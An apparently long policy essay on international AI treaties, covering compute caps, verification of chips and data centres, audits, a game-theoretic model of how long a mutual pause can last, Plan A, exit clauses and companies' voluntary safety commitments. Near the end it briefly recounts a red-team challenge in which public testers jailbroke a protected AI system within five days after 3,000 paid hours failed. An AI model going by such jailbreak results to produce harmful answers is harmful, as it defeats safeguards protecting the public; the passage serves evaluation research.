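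Other industries already require processes such as audits and incident reports. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses the safety culture of a nuclear plant, its staff read the plant's procedures and interview employees. An AI auditor could likewise check that a company has an emergency plan and that its engineers know about it. But the company might complete every required process without changing its planned release date for a model.

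Safety outcomes make a poor basis for a duty, even though the aim is to improve them. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent and an agreement halves it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years would rise only from 90 to 95 per cent, so five years without one would be almost no evidence that the agreement had worked. Smaller incidents happen often enough to count, but a company that looks hard for them will report more than a careless one, so a duty to keep the rate low would penalise the more careful company. Scholefield and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reporting for a different reason. They think people may support stricter rules only after seeing evidence of harm.

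Many draft agreements combine duties, using a compute threshold to select models for scrutiny and evaluations or audits to determine what happens to them. An imprecise threshold does less damage this way, since a harmless model above it only has to pass some tests. If models above the threshold are banned outright, an error in setting it will either permit dangerous models or prohibit useful ones.

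### Three drafts and what they would add

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 relies mainly on evaluations by AI safety institutes, which could order a pause. The institutes would set the compute threshold themselves and examine models above it at intervals during development. They would have more access than ordinary users, in some cases to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Accredited private auditors could audit security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used.

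The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only because the companies agreed to it. The treaty would make testing compulsory, start it earlier and, above all, give a public body the power to stop the work. How much it raised standards would depend on whether the institutes used that power, which is hard to check from outside. An institute may get close access only to models developed in its own country, so each would have to accept the others' findings. A government that wanted its companies to continue the work could appoint a lenient institute without breaking the treaty.

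The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his colleagues work, relies on compute instead. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, as their proposal does. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, so a company couldn't escape the limit by moving most of the training to a later stage. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government would have to send the training code to a new international agency in advance. The run could go ahead if the agency didn't reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline.

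Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, and would update their chip register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction. The agency's council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Almost all of this goes beyond current practice. Leading developers would have to stop training larger models, and governments would have to open their data centres to permanent foreign supervision. The central duty is easier to check than a finding of unacceptable risk, but it requires much larger sacrifices.

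Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 to check governments rather than companies. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, an International AI Organisation would certify that a state met international standards. To be certified, the state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Companies would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold (the proposal suggests 10^24 FLOP), and cloud providers could turn away anyone without a licence.

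The EU already bars AI systems that break its rules from its market, but certification would apply to a country's whole system of regulation and give other governments a commercial reason to improve theirs. The trade limits resemble those of the Montreal Protocol. Because the organisation would mostly examine laws and regulators, it would see relatively few company secrets. But it might certify a state with excellent laws that nobody enforces. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the military systems that rival governments may fear most.

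### Checking compliance in layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a party's declarations are true and checking that they are complete. For declared work, inspectors need to know that each model came from the training described and that the test results are real. To find undeclared work, they have to account for all the computing in known data centres and search for hidden ones. A violator will choose whichever route is least risky. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a well-informed violator will build a hidden data centre and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught.

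| Layer | What it can reveal | Readiness in work from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a party admits to | Possible now |
| Chip counts | Missing or smuggled chips | Customs and sales records are usable now, but trackable chips need research |
| Data-centre inspection | What known chips are doing | Visits are possible now, but reliable measurement is not |
| Hardware that reports or limits use | Whether a chip did forbidden work | Some features are on sale, but a determined state could probably get round them |
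| Auditors | Company practices and the honesty of tests | Basic audits exist, but the most rigorous are not yet feasible |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Possible now, with unknown reliability |

Declarations are easy to make, and they become useful once they can be checked against other records. Chip counts can provide those records because few companies make advanced AI chips and every sale leaves traces. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible form of verification, followed by remote sensing (such as satellite images), inspections, and devices built into the hardware.

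Counting only new chips would not be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Suppose 100,000 H100s disappeared before the count began. A few years later they might be 1 per cent of the world's stock, but at half speed they could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. Scher and colleagues also do not expect voluntary registration to solve this, because the US and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

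Inspectors have a harder job inside a data centre, because the chips that train new models can also run existing ones for customers, and the difference isn't visible from the outside. One way to tell is to rerun a sample of the work. The operator declares each job and keeps records of its intermediate stages. Inspectors pick a few stretches at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Power meters or similar sensors then show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this approach, such as how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

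Small measurement errors also matter. At a site with 100,000 H100s, meters accurate to 1 per cent could miss the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in a little over three weeks. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant to detect violations involving thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 H100s running at half speed for three months would perform nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, several times the amount MIRI wants to prohibit. A lower limit therefore needs more precise instruments, and a drafter who lowers it to be safe may create a duty that nobody can check.

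Chips that record or restrict their own use could automate much of this work. Some of the necessary security features are already common because they protect against hackers. But a government has good reason to distrust a chip that its rival designed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rivals could come to trust a guarantee processor, which accompanies an AI chip and can confirm what the chip has done or prevent it from doing certain things. The rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could supply its own processor for the same device, which would lock if the two gave different outputs. They would also need a tamper-proof case that both sides trusted, and Aarne and Petrie consider the science of such physical protection less established than that of software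 security.

Someone would have to watch the factories too. If an attacker altered 1,000 devices and inspectors thoroughly tested one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. If the attacker altered only 100, the chance would be just under 10 per cent. Sampling therefore works better against a state that needs many altered chips to train a model in secret than against one that wants to steal a finished model, which may take only one altered device. In 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably evade both built-in features and attached devices until researchers made substantial progress.

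Outside auditors can examine things that instruments can't measure, such as how a company decides whether to release a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

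This is a serious limitation for an agreement between rivals. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on outside auditors, and an American investor may be content with an audit that assumes the company is broadly honest. A Chinese official who suspects the company and the US government of cheating together would need an audit that doesn't assume this. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep adjusting their systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

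Employees may notice what auditors miss. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only 20 people know. But real employees influence one another, and a government that picks them for loyalty or threatens their families could bring the chance close to zero. MIRI's draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and would require governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection. A programme like this could start soon because it needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state determined to silence people.

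*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments wanting verification in the near future would probably have to depend on such low-tech methods. They would have few examples to follow, since the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an undated overview of international efforts, lists no existing initiative on compliance mechanisms.

### When proof of compliance gives away secrets

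A state may refuse to be inspected even if the check would work perfectly. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarizes their argument as follows: a state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. A rival that learned where a country keeps its AI chips and what it uses them for might also learn which sites to attack or which methods to copy.

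Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in related work that the severity of this conflict depends on the technology. It gets worse if inspectors can't easily distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones, because they have to look more closely. It also gets worse if the technology is closely tied to other activities, because a closer look reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement. AI has both problems. The same chips can train a military planning model or run a customer-service chatbot, and a single data centre may serve a ministry and a bank.

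*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that an agreement limited to superintelligence has better prospects because a race to build it would be self-defeating, so states could accept an imperfect trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. This argument will persuade only governments that also see such a race as self-defeating.

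The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret biological weapons programme. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the convention as a warning and argues that limits on military AI may do little for security without credible verification.

Rivals could protect their secrets by putting a neutral party between them. In MIRI's draft, the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors, who would report only what was relevant to the treaty. The agency would keep declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and security testers under strict conditions. They suggest, for example, that a few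 members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site. However, an agency that held training code from many countries and a register of their chips would be an obvious target for spies. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the risks of their plan.

Another way is to design checks that reveal only whether a party has complied. A guarantee processor that both sides trusted could confirm that a chip had taken no part in a forbidden training run, without disclosing the model or its data. Inspectors could rerun declared jobs in a small computing cluster that both governments guarded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. This would make later inspections less intrusive, and governments could start before they had agreed on anything else.

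Nuclear negotiators faced some of the same problems, including the need to protect secrets while accounting for dual-use items across a whole country. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states would probably not accept verification as costly for AI as for nuclear arms, because AI security was then a fairly low priority, but they might accept costlier verification as the risks became pressing.

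Checking some duties also reveals more than checking others. A chip count reveals roughly how much computing power a country has, which a rival's intelligence services may already have estimated. Testing a model with access to its weights exposes what the developer most wants to protect. So the duties most closely tied to safety tend to be the hardest to check, and checking them tends to reveal the most.

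Drafters could therefore have foreign inspectors count chips and confirm that the right model was tested, while a national institute ran the test and kept the details confidential. The institute could still be too lenient, but it would have less discretion if the parties had agreed on the tests and pass marks beforehand.

### Whether anyone can draft such a treaty, and whether it could work in China

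Several groups have drafted AI treaties, though sceptics sometimes object that nobody can say what one would contain. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would have the parties review the cap at least once a year. Under MIRI's draft, a country would have to accept up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year, each within 24 hours of the agency's request. MIRI describes its numbers as guesses and leaves many definitions to later annexes, as one would expect before any negotiation.

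Governments have often set a goal first and settled the terms later. In 1946 the US and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan to prevent the production and use of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how. From 1963 onwards they dealt with parts of the problem in separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons, and missiles.

Years of negotiation without a shared goal may produce very little. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021 that the world needed a binding pandemic agreement, but they did not agree on what governments should do differently in the next pandemic. The text they adopted in 2025 leaves national governments in control of their own health policies.

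Drafters can specify a compute limit or a pass mark for an evaluation, but nobody can yet show that every model that meets such a requirement is safe. Better evaluations might make that possible, but better drafting won't.

Another objection is that many proposed checks would suit democracies but fail in China. They rely on private auditors, employees who speak out, and regulators who can defy their own government. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials often have a stake in the success of companies in their region. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and this changed only after Beijing sent in its own inspectors.

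This is a good reason to prefer checks that don't depend on the regulator's independence. If foreign inspectors can examine a power meter, its reading doesn't depend on who runs the ministry. China already accepts IAEA inspections at some civilian nuclear sites, where the inspectors work with agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. Those agencies need to be competent and to give access, but they don't need to be independent, and an AI agreement could set the same requirements.

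Strong central control may even help if a company or province cheats against Beijing's wishes, but it offers no protection if Beijing itself cheats. American regulators might not offer much protection if Washington cheated. Scher and colleagues would therefore have the US and China each gather their own evidence as well as support a common agency. Chinese negotiators would probably insist on this anyway, since many leading developers are American and the independence of American regulators would do little to reassure them.

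## Deterring violations and keeping restraint in force

A government considering breaking an AI agreement has to consider whether the other parties would find out, whether they would still have time to act, and what they would do. Deterrence can fail on any one of these points, even if the other two are sound. Inspectors who discover a secret training run after the model is in use are too late to deter it, and a rival will ignore a threat if carrying it out would hurt the threatening country more than the violation did.

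In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan combines these conditions in a model of two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. One country, the leader, starts six months ahead of the other, the follower. The model adds a rival to Gan's earlier model of a single AI programme to examine how long an agreement can last when either side might secretly restart.

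### How long a paused leader stays ahead

If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower takes 12 months to catch up in the model, rather than the six one might expect. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

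When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the relation is

*catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u*,

where *u* is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion is four times as fast, the ratio is about 2, and a lead of six months gives the leader about 12 months. As *u* approaches zero the ratio approaches 1, so a follower that copies nothing catches up in six months.

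In the full model, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Gan inferred this share, which nobody has measured, from the AI Futures Project's figures for the lag (six months) and the catch-up time (12 months). The lag is plausible, since Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The catch-up time, however, is a judgment about something that has never happened.

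The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, the restart time is zero.

### Two conditions for cooperation

Two countries each get a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate that the countries choose and pay for in advance. If it turns up within the response window, the other country ends its pause and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

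Monitoring has to deter cheating. A cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it in time, so it no longer expects to gain once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. That threshold is low, but it only removes the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time, so a government that doubts its rival's judgment would want much closer monitoring.

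Both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each than the race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that buys one finding every 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of detection takes 6.89 months to reach 32 per cent, a period he calls the critical window. If the response window is shorter than that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

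Even when both conditions hold, the two countries may race because each expects the other to. The model shows when cooperation is possible, but not whether governments will cooperate.

### Why the time runs out

During the pause, neither country's AI advances, but both countries' computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in the model. A follower that cheats later therefore starts with more computing power and catches up faster.

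| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Someone comparing the two countries' models at that point would see no change since the first day.

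A detection standard that is good enough when the parties sign can therefore fail later. For example, inspectors who always uncover cheating within ten months would catch it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
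| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |

The model stops applying at 31.8, because the pause would then end before a cheater could catch up. The rows on restarting and on computing power may be the most useful to a drafter. A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months, so a government needs to decide in advance who can order a restart. Since faster growth in computing power ends the agreement sooner, a limit on new chips should make it last longer.

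### A response the other side would carry out

Once the leader learns that the follower is cheating, it gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It therefore restarts, which makes its threat to restart credible. But this depends on the race being survivable. The example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 20 per cent if only one advances.

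Gan also tests the much higher risks from his model of AI development, where a race from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent. At those odds, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join a race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after about six months. Cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, so that development at full speed carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once.

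Severe danger makes a pause more valuable, but it also makes it harder to believe that a government would respond to a violation with a full race. It could avoid this problem by threatening a less dangerous response, such as cutting off chip supplies, though the model doesn't include one.

### When the rivals are closer

A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, so no agreement can begin. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months and makes an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

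If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. Whether cooperation can start, and how long it can last, then depends on how big a decisive lead has to be. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

How long cooperation lasts also depends on how control is split. In the main example, each country gets half of the control over the outcome if they race. If the leader would get 55 per cent, the follower gains less from pausing and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. If the leader would get 45 per cent, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. An agreement that gives the weaker party more may therefore last longer.

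### Why the dates are illustrations

The shrinking window is the stronger part of the result. If computing power keeps growing while capability stands still, a country that cheats later will catch up faster, whatever numbers one puts in. The dates are much weaker, because most of the inputs are assumptions:

- Strategic control is worth four times as much to each country as everything else it gains by surviving. Gan says no evidence guides this choice.
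- The cost of monitoring, the risk in each outcome and the cost of development are chosen values.
- The follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4.
- Evidence of cheating is always true and public, so the parties never argue about whether a violation took place.

The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind, restart, and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only reaching that point first mattered, the follower would have no reason to cheat. Gan describes his dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

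### A stricter standard that helps the agreement last

In the model, the follower's safety research produces half as much knowledge as the leader's. An agreement could require the two to match and have inspectors verify that they do. Over a 36-month pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan reduces the 10 per cent risk assumed in the payoffs for a pause by the same proportion, to 6.8 per cent. The pause is then worth slightly more to both countries, and they have less reason to cheat. The critical window drops from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Some of the benefit would remain as long as checking the safety work raised monitoring costs by less than 27 per cent.

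Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research raises the standard in a country that was doing less. It also makes the agreement last more than six months longer. In the tariff treaty that Downs and colleagues modelled, by contrast, deeper cuts needed longer punishments. Safety research in Gan's model doesn't make a country's AI more capable, so requiring more of it gives a cheater no extra advantage. Negotiators may therefore sometimes be able to make an agreement both more demanding and more durable.

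But this result relies on Gan's generous assumption that only a country that complies benefits from the extra safety. A country that learned how to make its models safer would still know how after breaking the agreement. If the risk also fell by the same 3.2 percentage points when one country cheats and when both race, then by Gan's formulas the critical window would rise to about 7.4 months and cooperation would end around month 17, sooner than with no safety requirement. Drafters could make part of the benefit depend on compliance, for instance through shared testing facilities that a violator could no longer use.

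The burden of the standard matters for the same reason. With Gan's payoffs, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 0.03 to each country. A standard whose burden exceeded 0.03 for each point of risk it removed would make the pause less attractive and shorten it.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of Gan's inputs, published a proposal called Plan A, which its *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The researchers believe that people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

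A 60-month pause is far longer than any period in Gan's example. If his equations are extended to that length, cooperation ends at about month 37, even when monitoring costs half as much. After four years, the follower would need only about two months to catch up.

Plan A's supporters give much more reassuring estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, reports the project's estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. These estimates differ so much from Gan's because Gan's follower turns its whole research programme to cheating, while the secret project has only the untraced chips. If inspectors can watch nearly every data centre, the estimate of more than a decade is the relevant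 one for secret violations. A country that expelled the inspectors and used everything it had would be closer to Gan's follower, except that its rival would know at once.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, raises the same concern as Gan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If a deal collapsed, he says, the parties might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had at the start. He wants them to be able to destroy any data centres built after the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's chips, or they could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. If this worked, both sides would be left after a collapse with roughly the chips they began with, which would largely address Gan's concern.

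Plan A would let companies in several countries reach the frontier before the pause, so that no single company or government dominates. That would make the rivals more equal and leave each less time to respond to a violation.

The threat to destroy data centres also has to be credible. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the *AI 2040* plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying them. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. The essay points out that radar can show that a country has launched missiles, whereas experts might disagree about whether an advance in AI is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI chips could trigger the destruction deliberately, because its rival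 would lose more.

The plan's supporters reply that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present, and they invite suggestions for a better procedure. This fairly answers the charge that the plan is worse than nothing, but it doesn't make the threat more believable. Gan can assume that every finding is clear, but real governments would have to decide whether an ambiguous one justified wrecking both economies. A series of smaller responses, agreed in advance, would probably deter ambiguous violations better. For example, a party could suspend the disputed research first and resume its own if the other refused.

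The authors themselves put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

### Why a way out can make deeper duties acceptable

A party that no longer wants to be bound can also leave openly. In July 2026 Finke surveyed how eight treaties deal with this, including START, the Washington naval treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. They mostly set out how a state can leave, and none sets a goal that would end the whole treaty once reached.

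Some treaties require members to give a reason for leaving. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events", citing the danger of missiles from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise it. The Paris Agreement requires no reason, and the US has left it twice. Countries can also violate a treaty without leaving it, as the Soviet Union did on a huge scale with the Biological Weapons Convention, which no country has left.

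An exit clause works like insurance and can let a government accept a stricter limit on AI than it otherwise would. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a strict limit will turn out well for it, worth 3, and a 30 per cent chance that circumstances will change and make the limit a serious mistake, worth −10. The limit is then worth −0.9 on average, and the government refuses. If it could leave early and lose only 1, the limit would be worth 1.8 on average, and it would accept. Without the clause, it might accept only a mild limit, worth 1 if all went well and −2 if not.

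The same clause makes each promise less valuable to the other parties, who have to plan for a possible withdrawal. A government could also threaten to leave whenever it wanted a concession. Finke's survey doesn't test whether treaties with exit clauses demand more of their parties, so the argument that they do rests mainly on reasoning. He argues that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to violate the agreement. If that is right, an exit clause would replace some secret violations with open withdrawals, which give the others more warning.

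Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement that limits the computing power used to train a model. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the limit and has started building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. An earlier study of 86 international agreements found that 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. A longer period would be safe if members could reliably see or stop such construction. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

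### Deciding when to relax a limit

A limit may also stay in force after it is no longer needed, and governments will be more willing to accept one if they know what would end it. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit first by how accurately they track the real danger, then by how much freedom they leave to states, how easily the parties can verify them, and whether they have worked before.

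| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A limit that ends on a fixed date is simple, but developers could spend the time preparing to race when it ends. If the limit instead ends after a period without incidents, that period provides little evidence about models the limit prevented anyone from building, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. A joint project might become more powerful than the governments that created it.

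For anyone who wants higher standards, progress in safety is the most attractive condition for relaxing a limit, since developers would have to produce better evidence of safety before they could build larger models. But such progress is easy to misjudge. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. After the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that had relaxed a limit after the first result would have been falsely reassured.

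Finke wants a new organisation to propose the conditions within five years, while the limit applies. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them in that time, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

This favors any government that wants the limit to end, because it can reject the conditions and then refuse the extension. An AI agreement could instead make the stricter rule the default, as the Montreal Protocol did, and keep its limit in force until enough parties accepted the conditions for relaxing it. Governments would then need a better reason to sign, and the right to leave at four months' notice might be part of that reason.

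## Judging companies' promises to governments

A company that makes a voluntary promise to a government accepts no inspections and risks no sanctions, and it can withdraw by rewriting its own policy. If such promises still changed what developers do, governments could raise safety standards with little effort. Three sets of promises offer some evidence: the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, those they made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the accord six of them signed with Donald Trump in September 2026.

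### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

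*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, becomes three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. A company earns a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 show that it has done what the indicator describes.

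The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60 per cent.

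These scores probably understate what companies do. A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing about what it did, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing. Companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their models' weights, and they may not be free to reveal what they have told governments. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

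Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise raised a standard. Suppose a company does 24 of the 30 things and publishes evidence for 16 of them, which gives it a score of 53 per cent. If it would have done 22 of the 24 anyway, the promise changed two. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, and their automated searches covered anything a company had done since the start of that year, so a practice that began in the spring could earn a point. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months on what they did under each commitment, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

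The original text, from July 2023, also covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose models never passed that level could have kept the promise without doing anything. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own current best, so it also applied to developers with less powerful models.

One possible effect of the commitments is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it five days after the first commitments, which included a promise to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks. The companies must have planned it earlier, perhaps during their talks with officials about the commitments. If so, the effect came before the promise, as can happen when governments prepare for a treaty before ratifying it.

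### The Seoul promise of 2024

Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four later. Their promise was narrower but could cost them much more. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it considered intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do as a model approached an intolerable level of risk. If a company could not get the risk below its own threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

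By November 2025, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories still had no published framework. The number had probably not fallen by March 2026. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic and 11 other companies had adopted such frameworks. They did not count the signatories separately, but if only these twelve companies had frameworks, at least eight of the twenty signatories had none.

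The promise to publish a framework required nothing new of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had each published one before the summit. It could only make dropping their frameworks more embarrassing. Up to nine other signatories published their first framework after the summit, though the promise may not have prompted all of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, so the promise probably played a part.

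The main rival explanation is that companies were preparing for laws that would require frameworks anyway. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of rules that now call for them. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, California's SB 53 became law that September, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. All three came after the February deadline, but the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024, so companies could anticipate some of these rules.

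Since January 2026, one of these laws, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, whatever they promised in Seoul. The promise therefore adds much less for those companies now than it did in early 2025. But it may have helped bring about the law, because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do.

A company can also publish a framework without changing how it tests or releases its models. Nobody has shown that the nine companies test their models longer, or withhold more of them from release, than they would have without a framework.

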